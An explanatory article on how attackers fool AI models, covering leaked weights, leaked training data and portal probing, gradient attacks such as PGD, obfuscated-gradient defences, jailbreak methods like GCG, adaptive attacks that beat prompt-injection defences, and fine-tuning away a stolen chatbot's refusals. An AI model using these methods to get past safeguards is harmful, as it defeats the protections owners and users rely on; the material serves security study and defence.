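# How attackers gain the knowledge to fool AI models: leaked weights, leaked training data and probing through web portals

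## What an adversarial attack is and what an attacker can know

An adversarial attack is an attempt to make a trained AI model give a wrong or forbidden output with an input built for that purpose. The attacker changes only the input, not the model. For example, printed eyeglass frames can make a face-recognition system take the wearer for someone else. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reference document on the subject, traces the problem back to 1988 and, in spam filters, to at least 2004. Research grew quickly after 2013, when two groups independently found an effective way to build such inputs against neural networks, the kind of model behind most of today's AI.

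How hard an attack is depends largely on what the attacker knows. An attacker with a copy of the model can work out its mistakes in private, while one who sees only its answers on a website has to find them by trial and error, where the owner can watch.

### Classifiers, weights and loss

The simplest model to attack is a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes. For example, a spam filter might compute a score for each e-mail. The score starts at −3, goes up by 2 for every "free" and by 1 for every exclamation mark, and goes down by 1 for every "meeting". If the result is above zero, the filter labels the e-mail as spam. The four numbers −3, 2, 1 and −1 are the filter's weights, or parameters. Its architecture is the rule for what to count and how to combine the counts. Together, the weights and architecture determine what the filter does with any e-mail. Large models also have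 weights and an architecture, but the weights number in the billions and the architecture is too complex to follow by eye.

Nobody types the weights in by hand. They come out of training, which needs a stock of examples with the right answers attached (here, e-mails that people have already sorted) and a loss, a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, an early paper on attacks against learning systems, write the training data as pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) of an input and its correct label. Training then searches the family F of functions that the architecture allows for the one with the smallest total loss ℓ:

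f* = argmin over f in F of Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

A common choice of loss is the squared error, (f(x) − y)², which is zero when the prediction is exactly right. Training a model to minimize the loss makes sense if future inputs will resemble the training data, an assumption that statisticians call stationarity. An attacker can violate this assumption by choosing inputs unlike the training data.

Attackers can use the loss too. With the weights held fixed, they can measure how fast the loss rises as each input value changes. These rates form the gradient, which shows which small changes to the input would raise the loss most. Attackers need the weights to compute it exactly.

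Suppose an advertisement contains "free" twice and one exclamation mark. Its score is 4 + 1 − 3 = 2, so the filter blocks it. If the sender adds the word "meeting" twice at the bottom, the score drops to 0 and the filter lets the e-mail through, although any reader can see that it is the same advertisement. The altered e-mail is an adversarial input, which researchers usually call an adversarial example.

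People often cannot see what makes an altered image fool a model. In one experiment that Vassilev and colleagues describe, researchers put black and white stickers on road signs and an image classifier misread them. Work on digital pictures usually limits the attacker to a maximum change, called the perturbation budget and written ε. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, a survey and theory of attacker knowledge for image classifiers, cite two typical budgets: 0.3 per pixel for handwritten digits, on a scale from 0 to 1, and 8 per colour value for small photographs, on a scale from 0 to 255. The budget roughly stands in for a human judgement that the picture still shows what it showed before. An attack is targeted if the attacker wants one particular wrong answer, such as a stop sign read as a speed limit, and untargeted if any wrong answer will do.

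A large language model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is also a classifier of sorts. It scores every possible next fragment of text given the text so far, the software picks one, and the process repeats. Developers train these models further to refuse certain requests, and an adversarial input here is one that gets the forbidden answer anyway, which practitioners call a jailbreak. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of ASCII art, pictures made of keyboard characters. A chatbot that refuses a request containing a forbidden word may comply if the attacker draws the word instead of typing it. A numerical budget fits this case badly because text can't be changed in small steps as brightness can, and the two requests mean the same thing while sharing hardly any characters.

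### Attacks on a finished model and attacks on its training

None of these examples involves tampering with the model's training. Barreno and colleagues call such attacks exploratory. The attacker learns about the model, through probing or offline analysis, and exploits weaknesses it already has. In a causative attack, the attacker influences the training data so that the model learns to make mistakes. Barreno and colleagues use the running example of an intrusion detector, a program that classifies network traffic as normal or hostile. An exploratory attacker looks for hostile traffic that the detector already lets through, while a causative attacker slips doctored traffic into the training data so that the next version will let a known exploit through.

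The same paper also sorts attacks by whether the attacker wants hostile inputs to get through or wants to cause so many errors that the owner switches the system off, and by whether the attacker cares about one particular input or any that works. Those distinctions have lasted less well than the one between exploratory and causative attacks, which survives under other names. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish training-time attacks, or poisoning, from deployment-time attacks, which include evasion, the kind that uses adversarial examples. Some attacks involve both stages. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a trigger pattern during training and later puts the same pattern into an input. If a model keeps learning from the traffic it receives, an attacker can also shift it gradually, which may be hard to detect.

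Attacks that rely only on leaked training data are exploratory rather than causative, because reading a training set does not alter it. A thief who copies the sorted e-mails and studies them at home, for example, has changed nothing in the filter. Vassilev and colleagues make a general distinction between an attacker's capabilities and an attacker's knowledge, since someone who cannot modify the data or the weights may still mount a much stronger attack after seeing them.

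### What there is to know

The table lists what an attacker might know, with the spam filter as illustration. It follows the categories of Fenaux and Kerschbaum closely.

| Kind of knowledge | What the attacker has | For the spam filter |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Every number the model learned | −3, 2, 1, −1 |
| Architecture | The model's structure without the learned numbers, or a shortlist of likely structures | "It adds up weighted counts of three things" |
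| Training data | The very examples used in training | The sorted e-mails |
| Data of the same kind | Other examples from the same source | Later e-mails from the same inboxes |
| Training method | The training code and settings, or a single fact about them | "They used squared error" |
| Scores | The numbers that come back for inputs the attacker submits | 2 |
| Labels | Only the final decision on those inputs | "Spam" |
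| Defences in place | The safeguards around the model, with or without their settings | A block on any sender after ten rejected messages |

Of the items in the table, only scores and labels are obtained one input at a time, through a portal, which can be a web page, an app or an API (a channel through which other programs can use the model). A query is one submitted input and the answer that comes back. A portal that returns numbers gives score access, and one that returns only the decision gives label-only access. The attacker either has the other items in the table or does not, and limiting queries cannot undo a leak.

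Research has paid the least attention to the last row, information about defences. Fenaux and Kerschbaum collected 83 papers, most of them recent, and none of the attacks in them used any such information. Some safeguards may therefore look stronger than they are. Vassilev and colleagues point out that many published defences held up against weak attackers and then failed against stronger ones, and they advise testing a defence against an attacker who knows about it.

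### Which knowledge contains which

Some kinds of knowledge in the table make others redundant, and Fenaux and Kerschbaum use this to order them. They treat each kind as an oracle, a source that the attacker can consult about any input. Knowledge A dominates knowledge B if an efficient program f can compute B from A, so that f(A(x)) = B(x) for every input x.

An attacker who has the weights can run the model on their own computer and get the scores and labels for as many inputs as they like. (This framework assumes that the weights come with the architecture. A bare file of numbers, with no hint of how to combine them, would be less useful.) An attacker who has only the scores can still work out the labels, because the label is the class with the highest score or, in the spam filter, depends on whether the score is above zero.

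Working in the other direction fails, though more badly at some steps than at others. Two models can give identical scores on every input except one, where their scores differ but their labels match. Someone who sees only labels can't tell these models apart, so no program can recover the scores from the labels. In the spam filter, for example, doubling all four weights doubles every score without changing any e-mail's label.

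Scores are sometimes enough to reveal a model's weights, as they are for the spam filter. A blank e-mail scores −3, one containing only "free" scores −1, a lone exclamation mark scores −2 and a lone "meeting" scores −4, and from these four answers the attacker can work out all four weights. Fenaux and Kerschbaum concede this for linear models, which only add up weighted inputs. Their claim is about non-linear models, for which infinitely many sets of weights can fit any finite list of answers. Their proof establishes only that exact recovery cannot always succeed. An attacker may not need exact recovery, and they note in the same passage that attacks can approximate a model's weights from its answers. The practical difference between knowing the weights and seeing the scores could therefore be much smaller than the formal one.

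Training data can't be simply ranked against weights, scores and labels, because the ordering holds only within each of four categories (model, data, training method and defences), and training data is in a different category from the other three. The sorted e-mails do not contain the numbers −3, 2, 1 and −1. Someone who also had the training code could use the e-mails to train a similar filter, but copying a large model exactly would require every setting, including the random choices made during training. It is also impossible to reconstruct the mailbox from the four numbers. An attacker who has both the e-mails and the numbers therefore has more information than one who has only one of them.

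The ordering does not rank knowledge by usefulness. In the data category, for example, an attacker would presumably prefer the training set to other data of the same kind, but the ordering places neither above the other, because by definition the two do not overlap and neither can be computed from the other. Fenaux and Kerschbaum separately compare the results of published attacks to study how much each kind of knowledge adds in practice.

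### White-box, grey-box and black-box

Most of the literature uses three rough labels for attackers. Vassilev and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including the training data, architecture and training settings. Their definition also includes attackers who know about the defences. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge beyond the ability to submit inputs and see scores or labels. A grey-box attacker's knowledge falls anywhere between the two.

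The grey-box category, "everything in between", is too broad to plan a defence around. Suppose that Ana has stolen the spam filter's four weights but has never seen the e-mails it was trained on, while Ben knows that the filter adds up weighted counts but doesn't know the weights. NIST gives both situations as examples of grey-box attacks. Ana can write her advertisement at home, check that it scores zero, and send it once, so a limit on queries would not slow her down. Ben still has to work out the weights, and if he has no e-mails to train on, the obvious way is to query the portal, so the same limit might be a serious obstacle for him. A security team that plans to withstand "grey-box attackers" therefore still has to decide whether to guard the weights file or the portal.

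The outer labels, white-box and black-box, are also used loosely. Madry and colleagues described one version of their widely used attack as black-box because they prepared it on an independently trained copy of the target. Fenaux and Kerschbaum found that this version relies on the architecture, the scores, the training data, the original training procedure and full knowledge of the defence, so the attacker lacks little besides the weights.

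The NIST document, published in March 2025 and still the current edition, is voluntary guidance. It defines query access as the ability to submit inputs and receive answers, and it divides black-box evasion into score-based and decision-based attacks, which correspond to score access and label-only access. For generative models such as chatbots, it adds that the level of query access varies. Some portals let the user adjust how the model picks its words, and some return the probability of each word or several alternative answers. These features give an attacker more control or information.

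The other common reference is MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems that the US non-profit research organisation MITRE keeps up to date, most recently in July 2026. It lists four kinds of access to a model:

- Full AI model access means complete knowledge of the architecture, the weights and the set of classes.
- AI model inference API access means legitimate use of the channel through which the model answers queries.
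- Access through an AI-enabled product or service is indirect: the attacker uses an application with a model somewhere inside it, and details of the model may turn up in logs or metadata.
- Physical environment access means a hand in the scene that the model's sensors record, as with stickers on a road sign.

MITRE also grades how far each technique has progressed, from feasible to demonstrated to realized. It grades access through an API or a product as realized, and full access and physical access as demonstrated.

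Ana is a white-box attacker under MITRE's definition and a grey-box attacker under NIST's general definition, because MITRE uses "white-box" for full access and does not require the training data. NIST's own usage also varies. Its chapter on evasion describes a white-box attacker as someone who knows the architecture and the parameters, without mentioning data. It is therefore better for a risk assessment to state which items in the table the attacker has than to rely on these labels.

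### Three routes

An attacker who wants to fool a particular model, the target model, can get the necessary knowledge in three main ways. With leaked weights, the attacker prepares inputs offline on a copy of the target, which MITRE notes is hard for the owner to detect. With leaked training data, the attacker trains a stand-in for the target, called a surrogate model, and relies on transfer, the tendency of an attack prepared on one model to work on another. With only a web portal, the attacker submits inputs and learns from the answers, which leaves a trail that the owner can monitor.

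Barreno and colleagues had already raised doubts in 2006 about secrecy as a defense against two of these routes. They observed that even a bare reply such as "Request denied" lets an attacker map which inputs a system accepts. An attacker who knows nothing about how the system separates accepted inputs from rejected ones could have to try every possible input, but one who knows the learning algorithm might need only a few well-chosen probes. They thought it prudent to assume that the algorithm is common knowledge. They were also unsure how much an owner gains by hiding the training set, since an attacker who understands the problem can guess much of what is in it.

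One route can also lead to another. With enough answers from a portal, an attacker may be able to rebuild the model behind it. This is called model extraction, and Vassilev and colleagues note that it often serves as preparation for the stronger attacks that inside knowledge makes possible, rather than as an end in itself.

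## What an attacker can do with the model's weights

With a copy of the weights, an attacker can compute the exact gradient of the loss. In the spam filter, the attacker can read the slopes of the score directly from the weights, because one more "meeting" lowers the score by 1 whatever else the e-mail contains. A neural network is harder to read because it passes the input through many layers, each of which multiplies numbers by weights and then applies a simple non-linear function to the results. The effect of changing one pixel therefore depends on the rest of the picture.

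An attacker who has the weights can use the chain rule of calculus to work out how the loss changes with each pixel. A program runs the picture forward through the layers and stores what each layer produces. It then works backwards from the loss, multiplying the layers' rates of change together until it reaches the pixels. Developers use the same procedure, called backpropagation, to train the model, but they calculate how the loss changes with each weight. One forward pass and one backward pass give the rate of change for every pixel at once, even for a photograph with 150,000 colour values. Nobody can run the backward pass without the weights, because every layer's rate of change depends on them.

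### One step along the gradient

The simplest gradient attack comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It takes a single step, and its usual name is the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original input, y its correct label, θ the weights, L the loss and ∇L the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The sign function keeps only the direction of each component of the gradient, +1 or −1, so every input value moves by the full budget ε in whichever direction raises the loss. The budget applies to each pixel separately, so moving an unimportant pixel less would not let the attacker move an important one further.

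A made-up linear classifier shows how much this achieves. It has 1,000 input values, each with a weight of either 0.05 or −0.05, and outputs "yes" when the score is above zero. The attacker starts with an input that scores 1.2 and may change each value by at most ε = 0.03, close to the usual limit of 8/255 for small photographs.

An attacker who knows the weights lowers each input with a positive weight by 0.03 and raises each input with a negative weight by 0.03. Each change reduces the score by 0.03 × 0.05 = 0.0015, so all 1,000 changes reduce it by 1.5. The score falls from 1.2 to −0.3, and the answer changes to "no". Changing each input by 0.024 would have brought the score to exactly zero.

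An attacker who does not know the weights could toss a coin for each input to decide whether to raise or lower it. Each change still moves the score by 0.0015, but about half push it up and half push it down. After these cancel, the net change is typically 0.0015 × √1,000, or about 0.05, while the attacker needs 1.2. The chance that a random pattern reaches 1.2 is below one in 10¹⁰⁰, so trying more patterns is hopeless.

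The gap between the directed and random shifts widens as the number of inputs grows. Goodfellow and colleagues write the directed shift as ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n the number of inputs. A random shift grows only with the square root of n. With four times as many inputs of the same kind, the directed shift would be 6.0 and the random one about 0.09. Pictures have thousands of input values or more, so changes too small to notice in any one pixel can add up to a large change in the output.

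Goodfellow and colleagues also tested the attack on real models that classify handwritten digits. With a budget of 0.25, it raised the error rate of a simple linear classifier to 99.9% and that of a neural network to 89.4%. The network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. People can still read digits altered this much because the originals are almost pure black and white.

They also tried random noise as a defence. A network trained on randomly altered digits still got 86.2% of adversarial digits wrong, compared with 17.9% for a network trained on adversarial examples. Random changes almost never point in the damaging direction, so a model learns little from them about the changes an attacker would choose.

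### Many small steps

Neural networks behave like the linear classifier above only close to a given input, which limits Goodfellow and colleagues' argument that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, a 2019 paper that divides a network's behaviour into its exactly linear regions, found that normal inputs and their adversarial versions lie in different regions. It also found that networks were considerably less linear in the direction of the sign attack than in a random direction. Many small pushes can still add up, but the slopes that the attacker measures at the original picture may be wrong once the picture has moved by the full budget.

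The remedy is to take smaller steps and measure the slopes again after each one. This is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard way to test a model:

x(t+1) = Π[x(t) + α · sign(∇L)]

- x(t) is the altered input after t steps. The attack usually starts from a random point within the budget instead of from the original itself.
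- ∇L is the gradient of the loss at x(t), which the attacker computes afresh at every step.
- α is the step size, which is normally smaller than ε.
- Π is the projection. It takes any input value that has gone past the budget and puts it back at the limit.

For example, a pixel might have a brightness of 100, with a budget of 8 and a step size of 2. If the slope stays positive, four steps raise the brightness to 108. A fifth would raise it to 110, but the projection brings it back to 108. If the slope changes sign along the way, the attack reverses direction, which the one-step attack cannot do.

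An attack that raises the loss step by step might get stuck at a minor peak. Mądry and colleagues tested for this by restarting PGD 100,000 times from random points around each of several pictures. The runs ended at many different altered pictures, but the final losses were nearly the same. The researchers conjectured that no other attack that uses only gradients would do much better, so a model that withstood PGD would withstand all such attacks. Later work found exceptions, but *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still calls PGD the standard benchmark attack.

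PGD is also the basis of the most successful defence, adversarial training. In place of the ordinary training objective, developers solve

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with every value of δ between −ε and ε

The inner part finds the most damaging change δ to each training picture, as an attacker would, and E averages the resulting loss over the training data. The outer part adjusts the weights θ to make that loss small. In practice, the developers attack their own model throughout training and teach it the right answers to the altered pictures. Mądry and colleagues found that training against the one-step attack alone does not work at the larger budgets, because the networks learned to handle that attack but had no resistance to PGD.

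Attacks with more steps fooled their own defended model more often. The model classified small colour photographs from CIFAR-10, a test set with ten classes such as ships and frogs, and got 87.3% right without an attack. Accuracy dropped to 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. When they prepared the seven-step attack on a separately trained copy of the model, accuracy was 64.2%, so having the exact weights lowered accuracy by another 14 points.

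### How well defended image models hold up

A low attack success rate can mean that the model is strong or that the tester ran a weak attack. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) tries to rule out weak attacks with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes. They start with large steps to explore the allowed changes to the picture, and halve the step size whenever progress slows. The other two are FAB, which also uses the gradient, and Square Attack, which uses only the model's scores and so still works when the gradient is misleading. A picture counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it.

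Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, accuracy under attack was lower than the original papers had reported, and for 13 models it was lower by more than 10 percentage points. They presented AutoAttack as a minimum test, not the strongest possible attack.

*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, uses AutoAttack to rank defended models by robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that a model still classifies correctly under attack. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and ImageNet is a set of larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

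| Test set and budget | Best defended model, no attack | Best defended model, under attack | Undefended model, no attack | Undefended model, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | not listed | not listed |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% | 76.52% | 0.00% |

(The undefended ImageNet model has an older and smaller architecture, which explains why it does worse than the defended one even without an attack.)

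A thief who has the weights of an undefended model can expect to fool it on practically every picture. With the best known defence for CIFAR-10, the model gets about 6 pictures in 100 wrong without any attack, and an attacker can make it get about 20 more wrong. That is a large improvement, but robust accuracy is an average over pictures that the tester picked. An attacker who can choose which picture to alter needs only one that works, and at these rates would find one after about five tries, all of them offline.

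These figures have hardly moved for two years. Bunzel (2026) noted in *VanillaBench* in July 2026 that the newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists the same leaders for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Bunzel reports higher top scores, 75.28% for CIFAR-10 and 62.12% for ImageNet, for models that RobustBench puts at 73.10% and 58.92%. This is probably because Bunzel used the plain AutoAttack results, while the RobustBench tables show the lowest known robust accuracy, which includes results from stronger attacks by other researchers. If so, tailored attacks lowered these models' robust accuracy by two or three percentage points below their AutoAttack scores.

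More computing power alone is unlikely to close the rest of the gap. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained the current CIFAR-10 leader on 300 million synthetic pictures, as they report in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They also trained many smaller models to measure how robust accuracy grew with model size, amount of data and data quality. From these results, they predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time.

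Bartoldson and colleagues found that people also correctly labelled only about 90% of the attacked pictures. In about one case in ten, the attack had changed the picture so much that its original label no longer fitted, even though the change to every pixel was within the budget. The human study was small, but it suggests that 100% is the wrong target for this test, and that some attacks counted as successful on CIFAR-10 don't really cause the model to make a mistake.

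Adversarial training also makes a model less accurate on unaltered pictures. For each of the 30 defended ImageNet models, Bunzel looked up the accuracy of the same architecture with normal training. The defended models were 8.5 points less accurate on average. Among models with an exact architecture match, the gap was about 8 points on CIFAR-10 and 14 on CIFAR-100. The owner loses this accuracy even if the weights never leak. The defence also protects only against the kind of change that the model trained on. A model that resists small changes to every pixel may still fail when the attacker changes a few pixels a lot.

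### Defences that only hide the gradient

An easier defense is to deny the attacker a usable gradient. Suppose the owner of the 1,000-input classifier makes it return only "yes" or "no" instead of the score. A tiny change to the input almost never changes that answer, so its slope is zero nearly everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. But someone who has the weights can remove the yes-or-no step from their copy, follow the slope of the score and shift the score by 1.5 as before. The resulting input also fools the original classifier, because hiding the score didn't change which inputs the classifier gets wrong.

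Many published defences relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that their design made the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference whose inventors had claimed they could resist attackers with full access to the model, and found that seven had this flaw. The paper describes three ways in which defences obfuscate gradients, and a way round each.

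Some defences clean the input with a step that has no usable gradient, such as a filter meant to remove the attacker's changes. Because the cleaned picture looks much like the original, the attacker can run the filter normally in the forward pass and treat it as doing nothing in the backward pass. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, but it is good enough to guide the attack over many steps.

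Other defences altered the input at random before classifying it, for example by resizing it by a random amount. The gradient from one random draw is a poor guide to the next, so the attacker averages the gradient over many draws to find a change that works on most of them. A last group of defences ran the input through a long loop of computations, which made the gradient shrink to nothing or explode. Against these, the attacker rewrites the problem in terms of other variables so that the gradient does not have to pass through the loop.

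With these techniques, Athalye and colleagues completely defeated six of the seven defences that hid the gradient and partly defeated the other, within the limits on perturbation that the inventors had set. Four of the defences fell to 0% accuracy. Adversarial training, one of the two defences that did not hide the gradient, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

A model's owner can hide its gradient by accident. When a model is almost certain of the right answer, the gradient of the usual loss becomes so small that a computer rounds it to zero. Croce and Hein found a defended CIFAR-10 model on which PGD had failed for this reason. They divided the model's raw scores by a constant, which doesn't change any of its decisions, and PGD began to work. An attacker who has the model on their own computer can make this change with one line of code.

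Athalye and colleagues list several signs of a hidden gradient that an owner can look for. One sign is that an attack that sees only the model's answers does better than one that uses the weights. An attacker with the weights can do everything the other can, so this result means that the gradient attack was faulty, not that the model is safe. Another sign is that an attack fails even when it can change the picture without limit, since it should then always succeed by replacing the whole picture. RobustBench generally excludes defences that have zero gradients, use randomness or contain an optimisation loop, on the grounds that they often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust.

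### Why text is harder to attack

A language model's software splits text into tokens, fragments such as a short word or part of a longer one, and looks up a list of numbers for each. The rest of the model works on those numbers, so the attacker can compute a gradient for them just as for pixels. The gradient is harder to use with text, though. A pixel's value can change from 100 to 102, but slightly changing a token's numbers produces a list that matches no token, so nobody could type it. The attacker has to replace one token with another, and the gradient at the original token is a poor guide to the effect of that larger change.

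An attacker can't try every combination of tokens, because a model with 100,000 different tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ ways to fill twenty positions. In 2023 Zou and colleagues published a method called GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) that uses the gradient to narrow the search. It adds a short run of tokens to a request that the model would refuse, and defines a loss that falls as the model becomes more likely to comply. The gradient estimates how much each possible replacement token would lower this loss. These estimates are unreliable, so GCG uses them only to draw up a shortlist. It then tests several hundred candidates from the shortlist on the model itself, keeps the best one and repeats the process.

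This takes a lot of computation. According to Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, GCG takes 500 steps of 512 trials each to work out 20 tokens, or 256,000 trials in total. Each PGD run in AutoAttack takes 100 steps, each with one forward and one backward pass. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, call gradient attacks on text "still unreliable" and generally recommend methods that work on the text directly.

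They see this as the reverse of what happened with pictures, where simple programs that need little computing power break defences far better than any person can. With language models, skilled people working by trial and error still routinely beat such programs. Models that also accept pictures may be a partial exception, because pictures consist of numbers that an attacker can change in small steps.

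Defences for language models have looked better than they are because the automatic attacks are weak. Many developers tested their defences on a fixed list of known jailbreaks, or ran GCG without adapting it to the defence. Nasr and colleagues instead used adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs for a particular defence and keeps improving against it. They assumed that the attacker has plenty of computing power, as is normal in security research. For each of 12 published defences, they picked the approach that seemed most promising: gradients, a second language model that learns by trial and error to write better attacks, a search that builds new attacks from the best earlier ones, or human attackers.

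Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, though the success rates originally reported for the majority were near zero. Two of the defences try to protect an AI assistant from instructions hidden in the documents it reads. One marks the text the assistant should trust, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. A standard set of known attacks succeeded against them as rarely as 1% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. A third defence is a carefully optimised instruction that tells the model to refuse harmful requests. The gradient attack succeeded against it 96% of the time, and the trial-and-error attack 98%. More than 500 people also took part in an online contest, and between them they succeeded in every scenario.

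The percentages can't be used to rank the 12 defences, because Nasr and colleagues did not test them all in the same way. They are also weaker evidence about leaked weights than the image results are, because the search that beat the two document defences uses no gradients, and neither did the human attackers. An attacker with only a portal could in principle do the same. With current methods, gradients help much less in attacking a chatbot than in attacking an image classifier. But someone with the weights can still run the search in private, as often as they like, and submit only the attack that worked.

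### Retraining the model

A thief who wants forbidden answers from a language model may not need an adversarial attack, because the thief can change the model. Training taught the model to refuse only by adjusting its weights, so anyone who has them can undo this with more training. The thief collects examples in which the model complies and trains it on those, and it refuses less and less. This further training, called fine-tuning, needs only a small fraction of the data and computing power used to train the original model. The thief can also leave out the developer's filters, such as a program that screens questions before the model sees them, because they are not part of the weights.

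Retraining a stolen model helps only an attacker who wants its output for themselves. A spammer gains nothing by retraining a stolen spam filter, because the mail server still runs the original, so they have to find an input that the original gets wrong. But retraining can help an attacker who wants a chatbot to explain something dangerous that it refuses to explain, because the explanation can come from the stolen copy.

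Developers who publish their weights deliberately face the same problem, and most research on it concerns these open-weight models. Researchers aim for tamper resistance, meaning safeguards that survive fine-tuning. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) called this "an important and unsolved challenge".

One line of work extends the idea behind adversarial training. The developers simulate an attacker who fine-tunes the model, then adjust the weights so that this fine-tuning makes slow progress. A real attacker, however, can choose different data, a different learning rate or more steps than the simulated one. For images, the budget ε at least limits how much an attacker may change the input, but no similar limit applies to someone changing a file of weights on their own computer. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (May 2026) reports that simple attacks can defeat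 defenses against fine-tuning.

Defences are hard to compare. *TamperBench* (2026) describes a "crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation", in which each group picks its own attacks and its own measure of success. Testing of image defences was in a similar state before AutoAttack. TamperBench tries to provide a common test, and its first round subjected 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, to nine kinds of tampering. The test includes harmless as well as hostile fine-tuning, because customers who adapt a model to their own needs can accidentally weaken its refusals.

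A more promising approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered the initial training text so that the models learned less about dangerous biology topics. Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals and expose what it knows, but if the model never learned the material, the attacker has to find it and teach it to the model. The filtered models appeared to resist more hostile fine-tuning than any earlier study had tested, although the comparison is rough because the studies used different models, data and settings.

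Filtering makes the attacker's work harder but doesn't firmly limit what they can do, since someone with enough of the missing material could still train the model on it. It also works only for knowledge the developer is willing to leave out. A company that wants its model to help vetted biologists with the same topics can't filter them out, and a thief who copied that model's weights would get the knowledge along with the refusals.

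## What an attacker can do with the training data

Someone who has a model's training data but not its weights can train a surrogate on the data, attack that, and rely on transfer to the target. The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker obtains data, which may be the leaked training set, part of it, or other data of the same kind. Sometimes nobody has to leak anything, because the owner used a public collection such as ImageNet and the attacker only has to find out which one.
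2. The attacker trains one or more surrogates. The target's architecture is usually unknown, so the attacker picks a common one, or several different ones. (An attacker with access to a portal can also train the surrogate on the target's own answers, which is a form of model extraction.)
3. The attacker runs a gradient attack such as PGD on the surrogate, using the surrogate's weights.
4. The attacker sends the finished input to the target.

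Only the last step involves the owner's system, so a limit on queries doesn't hinder the attack. But the attacker gets no feedback, and a failed attempt may alert the owner. *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap* (Richards, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a hospital that uses a model to judge patients' pain from their faces. People who fake pain to get drugs can't test expressions on that model beforehand, but they could collect pictures of faces in pain and train their own model on them.

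Suppose the thief trains a surrogate spam filter on the stolen e-mails and gets the weights −2.8, 1.9, 1.1 and −0.9 instead of the real filter's −3, 2, 1 and −1. The advertisement with two "free"s and one exclamation mark scores 2.1 on the surrogate. Adding "meeting" twice lowers the score to 0.3, which still counts as spam, so the thief adds the word a third time and gets −0.6. The real filter scores the same e-mail −1 and lets it through.

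The thief might add "meeting" a few more times to be safe, since the surrogate's weights are only roughly right. Attackers of image classifiers similarly use the whole perturbation budget instead of stopping at the first change that fools the surrogate, because inputs that the surrogate gets wrong with high confidence are more likely to fool the target model too.

### Why an attack on one model works on another

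The made-up linear classifier with 1,000 inputs shows how good a surrogate has to be. An attacker who had the real weights and could change each input by up to 0.03 could lower the score by 1.5, from 1.2 to −0.3.

Now suppose that the attacker has only a surrogate, whose weights have the same sign as the target's on a share p of the inputs. The attacker moves each input in the direction that lowers the surrogate's score. On 1,000p inputs this also lowers the target's score, by 0.0015 each. On the other 1,000(1 − p) it raises the target's score by the same amount. The total reduction is

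1.5p − 1.5(1 − p) = 1.5(2p − 1)

The reduction has to exceed 1.2 to bring the score below zero, so p must be above 0.9. A surrogate with 800 of the 1,000 signs right lowers the score by only 0.9, and the attack fails. If the attacker may change each input by 0.06 instead, the reduction doubles to 3(2p − 1), and any p above 0.7 is enough. Because a larger budget can make up for a worse surrogate, a transfer result means little unless the attacker's budget is also given.

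Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived a more general version of this. Let g be the gradient of the target's loss at the original input and ĝ the gradient of the surrogate's loss. If the change δ is small, the target's loss rises by about δ · g. Suppose that the budget ε limits the overall length of the change, rather than the change to each pixel. An attacker who knows the target's weights then moves the input by ε in the direction of g, and the loss rises by ε‖g‖, where ‖g‖ is the length of g. An attacker with only the surrogate moves it by ε in the direction of ĝ, and the loss rises by ε(ĝ · g)/‖ĝ‖. Dividing the second rise by the first gives

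R = (ĝ · g) / (‖ĝ‖ ‖g‖)

R is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so it is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. If R is 0.6, the surrogate gives the attacker about 60% of the effect that the real weights would. The formula changes slightly when the budget applies to each pixel separately. In the linear example, though, if the surrogate's weights are also all the same size, the cosine is exactly 2p − 1.

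A surrogate with a low cosine can still help an attacker a lot. One with 650 of the 1,000 signs right has a cosine of 0.3 and lowers the score by 0.45. That doesn't change the answer here, but it is about ten times the drop a random pattern typically causes.

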